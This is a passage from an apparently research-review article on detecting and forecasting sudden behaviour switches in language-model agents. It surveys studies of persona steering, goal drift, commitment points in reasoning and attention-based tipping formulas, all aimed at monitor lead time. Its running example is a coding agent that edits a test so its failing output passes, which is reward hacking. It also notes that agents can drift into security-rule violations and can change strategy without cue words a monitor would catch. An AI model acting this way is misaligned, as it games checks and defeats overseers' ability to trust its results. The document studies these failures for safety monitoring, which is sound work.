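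For a language model this is only an analogy, but an unlikely token resembles noise, and an unexpected tool error resembles a shock. If either causes the switch, an investigator has no reason to expect variance to rise beforehand.

### Evidence that adds up in log odds

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes a threshold crossing in language models. Its prompts contain up to 128 example questions, with answers that all fit the same unusual persona. As the number of examples grows, the model's own answers hardly change at first, then change quickly, and finally level off.

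Their account compares two hypotheses about the text x: the answers come from the target persona c, or they come from its complement c′, which covers all other behaviour. Bayes' rule gives the odds o, which are the probability of the first hypothesis divided by that of the second, once the model has read x:

o = [P(c) / P(c′)] × [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The two probabilities sum to one, so the probability of the target persona is o / (1 + o). Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the product into a sum:

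log o = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The first term of the sum is the *prior log odds*, which describe the model before it has any examples. The second is the evidence from the examples. The sigmoid function converts log odds back into a probability, as it does with a probe's score. Bigelow and colleagues then assume that the model gives the persona's answer with probability P(c | x).

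Suppose the prior log odds are −5 and each example adds 0.5, so that log o = −5 + 0.5N after N examples.

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.99 |

The log odds rise by 2.5 from each row to the next, but the probability rises by only 0.07 over the first five examples and by 0.42 over the next five. This difference arises because the sigmoid is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, not because the underlying process speeds up around the tenth example.

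After five examples, a monitor that could read the log odds could extend the line and forecast a crossing at ten. An observer who could only sample answers then would get the unusual one about once in 13 attempts, which is little evidence of what comes next. Because the log odds rise at a constant rate, there is no critical slowing down, and waiting for the variance to rise would be the wrong strategy.

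In practice, later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues therefore replace the straight line with a power law and add a term for steering:

log o = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly additional examples lose their effect. With b = −5, α = 0.5, γ = 1.58 and no steering, the crossing still comes at ten examples, but the probability is already 0.19 after five and only 0.75 after fifteen. The switch is more gradual because each additional example has less effect. This also makes the switch harder to forecast, because extending a straight line in log odds from zero through five examples would put the crossing at about seven.

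Steering means adding a vector to the hidden state while the model runs. To find the vector, the researchers averaged the hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracted one average from the other. They then added it with strength m. In the formula, this shifts the log odds by a·m whatever the examples are, so it works like a change in the prior. In the straight-line example, a shift of +2 moves the crossing from ten examples to six, and a shift of −2 moves it to fourteen. With the power law, the crossing comes at:

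N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

A small shift in the log odds can therefore have a large effect on behaviour when they are near zero and almost none when they are far from zero.

### What the fit does and does not establish

Most of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 yes/no questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α, leaving out some steering strengths each time, and then predicted the model's behaviour at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the number of examples at the crossing.

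These fits are very good, but they cover a narrow set of cases. The held-out data came from the same models and personas as the rest, so the test does not show that the fitted parameters carry over to new behaviour. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks were yes/no questions about personas. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts. An average can follow a smooth sigmoid even if the probability for each prompt jumps from near 0 to near 1, as long as the jumps happen at different numbers of examples. The results therefore support the formula as a description of average behaviour but don't prove that the log odds rise smoothly within a single run.

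The coding agent also writes much of its own context, whereas the experimenters chose examples that all pointed in the same direction. If a sentence about changing the test counts as evidence for that strategy, it makes the next such sentence more likely. A slow rise could then accelerate until it is hard to tell from a state jump.

### Hidden states that reverse within a few turns

There is direct evidence that internal states can change quickly. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two questions with reversed answers. By the end of these three turns, the probe scored false answers to new questions as more factual than true ones.

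The researchers next trained a probe to give the right result on opposite day as well. In a conversation about whether the model was conscious, this probe's scores still reversed for questions on that topic but hardly changed for general science questions. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. The reversals were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in one with 4 billion, so experiments on small models may understate how much internal states change in large ones.

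These reversals followed new messages that gave the model a different role, so they resemble shocks more than spontaneous switches. The readings came between messages, so they could not show how the state changed within a message. In the opposite-day conversation, the separation between true and false answers shrank after the instruction and reversed further as the examples followed, so the change was fast for a conversation but not instantaneous.

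### Twenty-six dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B

A small exploratory study looked for sharp changes in 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In 14 of them, the model had to avoid contractions such as "don't". The other 12 tested safety instructions with adversarial prompts. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and the study classed 20 of these failures as sharp, most often near turn 10. Hidden states at turn 5 predicted eventual failure with 71.4% accuracy. The study found no rise in variance before the failures.

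The 71.4% accuracy is weak evidence that a signal separates failures from successes. All 12 safety dialogues failed, so only the 14 contraction dialogues, with nine failures and five successes, could test this. The accuracy corresponds to 10 correct predictions, and always predicting failure would get nine right. The study also had 80 layers to choose from, and with so few dialogues some layers will predict the outcome well by luck.

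The label "sharp" is also questionable because the study recorded hidden states only every five turns, from turn 5 to turn 30. A change that took four turns could fall entirely between two recordings and look like a jump. Similarly, if an investigator sampled the log-odds example only at 0 and 20 examples, the probability would appear to jump from 0.007 to 0.99, although the log odds rose by the same amount with every example. "Sharp" can therefore mean only that the internal change took less than about five turns, which is a long time for a monitor that reads every token.

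The missing rise in variance is also inconclusive. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance, and each dialogue had at most six. Even a reliable null result would fit several explanations, including noise, shocks and steadily accumulating evidence.

The study also didn't intervene on the hidden states, so the patterns it found may accompany failure without causing it. It gives some reason to look for sharp switches in larger models, but it is too small to show how common they are or whether a monitor could predict them.

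### Drift along the assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe slower change in *The Assistant Axis*. They measured how far a model moves from its usual persona, the helpful assistant, during a conversation. They had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and averaged the hidden states for each role. The assistant axis is the direction from the average of all the roles to the average for the model's default behaviour. Projecting a new hidden state onto this axis gives a number for how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

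The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. In coding and writing, the average position stayed within the assistant's normal range. It moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

Another of their results suggests that the model mostly responds to the current message, even though this pattern looks like accumulated drift. The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous turn (R² of 0.10). If each message pushed the model a certain distance from wherever it was, as in the log-odds account, the message should predict the change better than the position. The model's average position may instead drift because the users' messages become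 more emotional or philosophical as the conversation goes on. Lu and colleagues note that those messages also depend on what came before, so the data cannot fully separate the two explanations.

Position on the axis has some connection to safety. In a two-turn test, the researchers gave the model a role and then made a harmful request. The model complied more often when the role moved it further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance was not the only factor, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant but the demon role produced more harmful answers.

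Lu and colleagues also limited the movement directly, with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the hidden state h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ = 5, a state at position 3 moves up to 5, while a state at position 7 doesn't change. Capping at several layers at once reduced harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. Capping acts on each hidden state as the model computes it, so it doesn't depend on predicting a switch.

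The axis would probably not help with the coding agent. Coding conversations barely moved along it, and an agent can edit a test while sounding exactly like a helpful assistant.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did find persona drift in coding in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real sessions with coding agents. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and scored from 0 to 3 how assistant-like the answer was. They discarded each copy afterwards, so the questions could not influence the session. They compared each score with the score after meaningless filler text of the same length.

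In a session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of the 23 models tested scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text than after the filler. The difference was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards. Text from unrelated sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect. This suggests the models were responding more to the kind of text in their context than to a gradual build-up of events. But the 12 measurement points were about 800 steps apart on average, so for most models the main data cannot show whether the change took one step or several hundred.

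Even truly gradual drift need not end in a switch. In *Drift No More?* (2025), models moved away from the user's original instructions over several turns, but the divergence levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it. A monitor that extrapolated the early trend linearly would have wrongly predicted failure.

### Smooth averages from sharp switches

Studies of *goal drift*, in which an agent moves away from the goal set in its instructions, often report averages over several runs. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. One rule was to save time by using stored login data instead of checking the user's token again. Comments in the code argued that this was insecure. The share of runs in which GPT-5 mini broke the rule rose over the episode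 and reached 100% by the ninth task.

Each task had only two outcomes, so the smooth part of such a curve comes from averaging ten runs. If half the runs break the rule at the fifth task, five agents may have switched sharply and for good while the other five have not switched, or all ten may have drifted to breaking the rule about half the time. The sequence within each run would distinguish these cases, because an agent that has switched for good breaks the rule on every later task.

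Averaging across runs can make sudden switches look like gradual drift. If ten runs each switch once, the first at step 1, the second at step 2 and so on, the average rises in a straight line by 10 percentage points per step, even though every run contains a single jump. Saebo and colleagues shuffled the order of the tasks between runs, which could well have spread out the switches in this way. In their results for Grok Code Fast 1 under the same pressure, one run broke the rule at every task and the other nine never did, so the average of 10% matches none of the runs.

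*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of all-or-nothing behaviour. In its simulation, agents traded stocks with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising emissions. Most of the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps, even under pressure, but several began to drift when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that had already drifted. In another test, the researchers reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps. The models then almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely. A group average of 0.5 would therefore mean that about half the runs had changed goal.

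The stock-trading experiments also show how a slow measure can disguise a fast decision within a single run. Menon and colleagues define drift by the money invested:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that conflict with it) / total budget

Some agents recognised a new goal and invested all new money accordingly, but did not sell their old stocks. Suppose such an agent holds 100 units in the wrong stocks and puts 20 new units into the right ones each quarter. Its drift score falls from 1 to 0.83 after one quarter and is still 0.5 after five, even though the agent changed its strategy for new money at once. The researchers reasonably count the failure to sell as drift, but the score's slow decline does not show how fast that strategy changed.

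Averaging over time can also hide whether a change was sudden or gradual. One measure in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) subtracts a model's average behaviour in turns 1–3 from its average in turns 18–20. A steady change and a jump at turn 10 can produce the same difference.

Psychologists and neuroscientists have dealt with these problems for much longer. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* explains that people may discover a rule suddenly but at different times, so the group seems to learn it gradually. It cites an early warning by the psychologist William Estes that infinitely many kinds of individual learning curve could produce the same average curve.

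However, single runs do not always show whether a change was sudden or gradual. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports an attempt to classify individual recordings of brain activity as a step or a ramp. About half fitted a step better and half a ramp, and the paper favoured ramps only because of other evidence. Even without averaging, noise can make a step look like a ramp, or the reverse.

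Switches are easier to study in language models because researchers can record the complete hidden state at every token and resume the same run from any token as often as they like. For the coding agent, they could estimate the probability of a test edit at every tenth token between 3,900 and 4,150. If the probability rises through intermediate values within a single episode, the switch is gradual at that scale. If it stays near zero and then jumps between two neighbouring points, they can repeat the estimate at every token in between. Comparing these estimates with a probe's score would show whether the hidden state changed before the behaviour did.

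### Warning signs that come from selecting failures

After locating the switch in each run, an investigator might align the runs at that point and look for warning signs before it. This avoids blurring the switches together, but it can create false warning signs.

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that changed state purely by chance, while the underlying conditions stayed the same. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these changes, as if the system had been approaching a bifurcation. This happened because they kept only the runs that changed state, which selected for runs where chance happened to push repeatedly in the same direction.

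In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) found the same pattern in a system with only one stable state, where no switch was possible. The pattern appeared before any unusually large random excursion. These excursions are rare but happen quickly, so even a monitor that detected one under way would have little time to respond.

The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Suppose an investigator collects 50 episodes in which the coding agent edited the test and finds that a probe's score rose over the last 100 tokens before each edit. The score may rise just as often when the agent goes back to repairing the function. The investigator therefore needs to compare these episodes with ones in which the agent failed the same number of repairs but did not edit the test, as when training a probe.

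## When a model settles on its next action

To find the commitment point, after which the model's preferred action no longer changes, an investigator stops the written reasoning at successive points, forces the model to choose an action at each one, and looks for the last change. In the coding episode, the results might look like this:

| Reasoning stops at token | Action the model chooses |
|---|---|
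| 4,000 | Repair the function |
| 4,020 | Edit the test |
| 4,040 | Repair the function |
| 4,060 | Edit the test |
| 4,080 | Edit the test |
| 4,100 | Edit the test |

The commitment point is token 4,060, where the model chose the test and every later answer is the same. The model had also chosen the test at token 4,020 but then changed back. Nothing in the two answers themselves tells them apart, so an investigator can identify the commitment point only by looking at later answers.

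In this example, the agent commits at token 4,060, after the onset of the switch but before the written announcement. At onset, token 4,000, it had started looking for a way to change the test but would still have repaired the function if forced to act. At token 4,110 it might write that it will update the expected value, and the edit takes effect at 4,150. A monitor that recognised commitment immediately would have 90 tokens of lead time before the edit, compared with 40 for one that waited for the announcement.

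A forced answer shows what the model would do now, while resuming the model and letting it finish shows what it would probably do after more reasoning. At token 4,040, for example, it might choose the function when forced but edit the test in most resumed runs.

### Commitment halfway through the reasoning

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) measured how committed gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, was to its next move in a 9 × 9 text grid. The agent had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, usually about 20 tokens apart, and at each one converted the model's scores for the four moves into probabilities.

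Across 1,276 decisions, the model committed to a move at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning, with a median of 524 tokens remaining. Before committing, it changed its preferred move six times on average. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

The researchers also looked for a written commitment, meaning a concluding sentence that names the chosen move, with no later sentence naming a different one. They found such a commitment in 753 decisions. In all but one, the preference had settled before the commitment, by a median of 523 tokens.

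That lead is measured against the formal conclusion in the text, not the first hint of a move. The model typically first mentioned a candidate move 30% of the way through the text, and only 37% of decisions settled before any such mention. The definition also tends to lengthen the lead, because a late sentence that considers another direction postpones the written commitment. Still, the probability of the eventual move rose in almost the same way when the researchers counted only the points before the first mention, so the model was not simply repeating a move it had already written down.

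Some early commitments may reflect a default rather than an early decision, because a preference that was there from the start and never changed also counts as early commitment. With no reasoning, the model gave "right" an average probability of 0.66 in the decisions where it eventually moved right. The corresponding figure for "up" and "down" was 0.14. Decisions to move right settled earliest, at 39% of the reasoning, and decisions to move down settled latest, at 61%.

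### Gradual on average, sudden in many traces

Okcu and colleagues conclude that preferences stabilise gradually. The chance that the preferred move would change by the next measurement fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last. But these figures are averages over many decisions, which can hide jumps in individual ones.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for jumps in confidence within single traces. They forced an answer after every sentence and measured how much each sentence raised the model's confidence. On mathematics problems, again with gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was mostly close to either its starting level or its final level.

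Scalena and colleagues place commitment at the largest rise in confidence, while Okcu and colleagues place it at the last change of preference. The tasks also differ. One sentence of mathematics can contain the result that settles the problem, whereas a move in the grid has only three alternatives. Scalena and colleagues also excluded problems the model could solve without reasoning and traces where reasoning added little confidence, which favours large rises in confidence. They did not test agents or tool use. Commitment can therefore be sudden, but neither study shows that it usually is for agents.

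They also tested whether the reasoning after the boundary matters. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered the same share after it. When they altered 50% of the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively, so the later text still had some influence.

### Information that does not control the action

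Okcu and colleagues tested whether a model changes its preferred move because it has corrected a mistake about the grid. At many points in its reasoning, they asked it six factual questions, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer went from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, in only 14 of those cases. In three other decisions, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to walk into it.

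They also computed a *belief-action gap*, which is the expected value the agent loses by not taking the best move, given what probes decode about its situation. In their constructed example, the chosen move is worth 2.47 and the best one 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. But the probes identified the agent's exact location 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. Reasoning therefore seemed to make the moves fit the decoded information better without making that information more precise.

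This result depends on a weak estimate of the agent's values, which the researchers inferred from its moves. The estimate predicted only 29% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing. The better fit after reasoning may explain some of the fall in the gap.

Their transplant test gives stronger evidence that the move depends on the reasoning more than the grid. They combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move, then forced the model to answer. The model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60–0.67, compared with 0.13–0.17 for the move from the grid's original decision. This happened whether they transplanted the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning.

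The researchers could often change the model's preferred move by adding one sentence that began with "Wait" and asserted that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time when its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Commitment therefore means that the model's own reasoning no longer changes the move, though new text still can.

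Edits to hidden states had much less effect. The researchers edited the hidden states at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could estimate how concentrated the model's probability was on one move. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector of the same size. Replacing the hidden states at all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

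A probe can therefore read information at a place where changing that information hardly affects the action. But the comparison with text is uneven, because the transplants replaced all the reasoning so far, while the edits left everything before the last 12 tokens intact. The probe also measured how decided the model was, not which move it preferred. Okcu and colleagues caution that other edits might work, and evidence from tool use supports this. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) steered hidden states and changed between 7% and 79% of decisions about calling a tool, depending on the model and task. The written reasoning often justified the new decision.

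### Early on some tasks, late on others

How early a model settles depends partly on whether it needs to reason. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout 215 of 522 responses. On harder science questions, the probe's accuracy started much lower and rose as the reasoning progressed.

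Models also differ in how early they settle. Scalena and colleagues found that Gemma 4 often settled after 13–23% of its reasoning, compared with 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. A model that settles early can also get stuck on a wrong answer. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a model that answers questions about images had already settled on the wrong option by the midpoint in 33.8% of its errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning has more logical flaws when the model becomes confident too early, and that larger models are more prone to this.

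Other decisions form late. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model had to decide whether to intervene. A probe applied before the model reasoned predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 achieved from the text alone. When the same model answered without reasoning, a probe reached an AUC of 0.997. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found a similar pattern for unnecessary tool calls, which a probe detected far better at the end of the reasoning than at the end of the prompt.

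Commitment also appears later under a strict definition. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counted a model as committed only once every later forced answer was also correct, and found that models mostly committed near the end. The model could sometimes give the right answer straight after the prompt but lose it while reasoning, so a correct early answer is not enough to show that the model has settled.

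### What commitment offers a live monitor

In the grid, a monitor that detected commitment immediately would have a median of 524 tokens before the move. But it cannot determine at that point whether the preference will change again, and high confidence is an imperfect guide. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the model switched at least once more in 8.9% of cases.

Forcing an answer at every point also takes a lot of computation, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise commitment directly. On mathematics problems, it fired at or shortly after the boundary in 92% of traces from gpt-oss-20b and too early in 6%. It caught only 62% of boundaries in Gemma 4.

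The monitor also has to know which action the model has settled on. This is easy when there are only four possible moves, but a coding agent can write any command, so the monitor would have to judge whether each forced action was harmful. Hidden states may not show whether an action is harmful either. Okcu and colleagues clustered similar hidden states and found that the same clusters became more common whether the model changed from a good move to a bad one or from a bad move to a good one.

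The grid experiment also measures single choices rather than changes of mode. The agent saw none of its earlier moves or reasoning, so no strategy could carry over in its context from one step to the next. The coding agent has two failures in its context when it turns to the test, and nobody has shown that it would commit as early as the grid agent did.

### Comparing repeated runs

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of settling without forcing the model to answer. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions, ten times each, by searching for and reading documents. At each step, they computed the cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point in the same direction) between the hidden states of every pair of runs and averaged the results. They then measured how much the runs varied in length by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps by the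 mean.

At step 4, questions with more similar hidden states had less variable runs (r = −0.35). The correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions. It also appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions.

Much of the correlation between hidden states and variability arises because runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar hidden states and to behave similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variability better than the hidden states did (r = −0.63). When Mehta and Datta controlled for text similarity, the correlation with hidden states fell to 0.09, which was not statistically significant. The correlation was also near zero on hard questions (r = −0.02).

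A monitor given three partial runs distinguished stable questions from variable ones with an AUC of 0.81. With all ten runs it reached 0.97, but that test excluded the middle 60% of questions, and the same features scored 0.73 on the full set. The three-run result also appears to come from the easier test. A monitor that only compared the retrieved text might do just as well.

This method compares separate runs, so it doesn't show whether the model changes its decision within a run. It also detects stability, not correctness. Questions the model consistently got wrong had an average similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for those it usually got right. The coding agent could look perfectly stable if it edited the test in all ten runs.

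Mehta and Datta also tried telling the agent to commit to a strategy at step 3. This reduced variability by 28% compared with neutral text of the same length, but the reduction compared with the ordinary agent was not significant, and accuracy did not improve. The neutral text also made hidden states more similar but did not make behaviour more stable, so similarity alone is not a reliable sign of settling.

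### Changes of strategy in the middle of reasoning

Reports of "Aha!" moments suggest that reasoning models sometimes realise their approach is wrong and switch to a better one. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested this on more than a million traces from crosswords, mathematics problems and sliding-block puzzles. They counted a shift when the text contained a cue such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the model had changed its strategy.

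A formal "Aha!" moment had to meet three further conditions. Earlier versions of the model, saved during training, had to fail the problem consistently and had to shift on it rarely. The current version's traces with a shift had to be correct more often than its traces overall.

Shifts occurred in 6.31% of traces, and the detector for formal "Aha!" moments fired on only 1.79% of samples. For the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without one. That comparison exaggerates the harm because it combines the three tasks, and shifts were most common in the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. In mathematics alone, accuracy was 14% with a shift and 33% without. In crosswords, it was 20% with a shift and 10% without, but this difference was not significant after the researchers controlled for the problem and the sampling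 temperature.

Even the mathematics result does not show that shifting causes errors, since a model may change strategy because it is already failing. The researchers also measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Higher entropy was associated with more shifts in crosswords but fewer in mathematics, and shifts at high entropy did not reliably help.

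By contrast, when the researchers asked the model for a second attempt and added an instruction to rethink, accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempts corrected 50,574 wrong answers and replaced 23,500 right ones with wrong ones.

The detector's most important limitation for monitoring is that it needs a cue word. It misses any strategy change the model makes without one, so the true number of shifts could be higher. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for reward hacking, because an agent that switches to editing the test may get the result it is scored on.

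### Why "wait" is weak evidence of a switch

The word "wait" can mark several kinds of behaviour. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found that different internal features before the word led to restarting, recalling knowledge, expressing uncertainty or double-checking. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, compared uses before and after the largest jump in the probability of the correct answer. They found that the model was often trying another approach before the jump and usually rechecking an answer it had already reached after it. Scalena and colleagues also found that models often hedged after committing to an answer, with little effect on the answer.

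Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations had some connection with real uncertainty. They were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe was not confident throughout. But they did not reliably occur near where the probe's prediction changed, so a monitor could not use them to tell when a switch happened.

How strongly "wait" indicates an error also depends on training. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into correct reasoning and let models continue. After reinforcement learning, one OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" soon after 73.7% of errors and 25.4% of correct passages. At those rates, if 5% of steps contained an error, only about 13% of "waits" would follow one. Before reinforcement learning, the same model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of errors and 19.9% of correct passages, so a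 monitor calibrated on that version would misjudge the later one.

A model can also manage without the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues trained a small model on solutions full of it and then applied reinforcement learning. Afterward, the word never appeared in about three million tokens of output, while accuracy rose from 41% to 78% and the neutral opening "Next" became almost five times as common. A coding agent could likewise move from the function to the test with a sentence that reads like the next step of an ordinary repair.

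## What attention reveals about a coming switch

When a coding agent switches from repairing the function to editing the test, it should draw on different parts of its context, even if it writes no cue word. To repair the function, it needs the function's code and the developer's instruction. To edit the test, it needs the test file and the value the function returned. A monitor could look for a shift in attention from the first set of tokens to the second. The shift would be most useful if it came before the agent committed to the edit.

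### A formula for the tipping point

The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo argued in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) that competition for attention can tip a model from good output to bad, and that a formula can predict how many steps this takes. They adapted the formula to whole models and tested it in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026).

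Their account reduces a transformer to a single attention head and sorts text into four types: neutral (A), good (B), bad (D) and anything else (C). Each type has a vector. The head then repeats three steps:

1. It takes the dot product of the latest item with every item in the context, and the softmax function turns the results into attention weights.
2. It averages the vectors of all the items, using those weights. The result is the context vector, which Johnson and Huo compare to a compass needle.
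3. It outputs the type whose vector has the largest dot product with the context vector, and adds that output to the context.

Suppose the head has just produced n good outputs in a row. The latest item is B, so each item P in the context has a weight proportional to exp(P·B/T). The effective temperature T controls how strongly attention favours the best match. In step 3, B's lead over D is then proportional to

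Σ (P·B − P·D)·exp(P·B/T) − n·(B·D − B·B)·exp(B·B/T)

where the sum covers the items in the original context. The first term is the lead that the context gives B, and the second is the amount that n good outputs have taken away. The output tips to D when the lead runs out, after this many good outputs:

n* = [Σ (P·B − P·D)·exp(P·B/T)] / [(B·D − B·B)·exp(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number.

Good output brings bad output closer only if the good vector B has a larger dot product with the bad vector D than with itself (B·D > B·B). Dot products grow with the length of the vectors, so a long enough D can meet this condition. If all the vectors had the same length, B·D could not exceed B·B, and a run of good outputs would only reinforce itself.

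The paper's example uses A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and the context ACCA. The table shows the calculation for T = 1 and two versions of C.

| | C = (0.2, 0.2) | C = (−0.2, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Each A adds to B's lead | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| Each C adds to B's lead | −0.141 | 0.102 |
| Lead from ACCA | 0.021 | 0.507 |
| Each B output removes | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Ratio | 0.14 | 3.34 |
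| n* | 1 | 4 |

The first version of C points towards D, so the output tips after one good item. The second points away from D, so the output tips only after four. In the coding episode, B might stand for repairing the function, D for editing the test and C for the failure messages. If failure messages pointed towards test editing, each one would bring the switch closer.

The formula can give the wrong count even in this simplified model. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) follows the second version step by step. The head produced two neutral items, then six good ones, and then a bad one. The formula predicted only four good items because it assumes that only B and D compete. Recalculating after the two neutral items, when the context is ACCAAA, gives 5.34, which rounds up to the correct six. A monitor would have to keep recalculating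 n* as the context grew.

This is a threshold crossing, as in the log-odds account of Bigelow and colleagues, so a monitor could in principle forecast it. Johnson and Huo propose a monitor that would raise an alarm when n* fell below a set value and would need only a few dot products per token.

### The test on six small models

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2, using prompts on subjects such as vaccines and the shape of the Earth. They computed vectors for good and bad content by averaging the hidden states of six example phrases for each, taken from the model's second-to-last layer. They report that, excluding control prompts, the formula was right for 16 of 18 model-prompt pairs, compared with 13 for a rule that always predicts an immediate tip.

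The difference is only three pairs. Since the simple rule was right 13 times, at most five pairs could test the more interesting prediction, that a run of good output comes before a tip. For timing, Johnson and Huo mainly checked whether the formula correctly predicted an immediate or a delayed tip. It was right in 15 of 16 cases, after they excluded two near the boundary. They also treat an error of one step as within the expected accuracy, so the test is weak evidence of whether n* gives the right number.

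One of the two methods for finding the observed tipping points uses the same kind of dot products as the formula, so it partly checks the formula against itself. The paper also gives 16 of 18 as the agreement between the two methods, which makes the figure harder to interpret. In the other method, which is independent of the formula, the language model Claude labelled 704 generated sentences as good or bad, and human labels agreed. But "bad" included off-topic and degenerate text, which models this small often produce, so an immediate tip may show only that the model was weak.

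The two methods disagreed on two pairs, both involving negation. "The Earth is not flat" is correct, but its vectors resemble those for "flat". The same problem could affect a coding agent that writes "I should not edit the test".

The most important limitation is that Johnson and Huo calculated dot products from averaged hidden states and assumed that attention follows them, instead of measuring attention weights in the test. A correct prediction would therefore show that hidden states contain information about the tip, as a probe might, but not that competition for attention causes the tip.

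There is also no direct test on a large model. Johnson and Huo cite an outside study in which 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to risky prompts contained harmful content. They find the study's patterns compatible with their formula, but they had no access to the model's hidden states and could not calculate n*.

### Attention to instructions over a long episode

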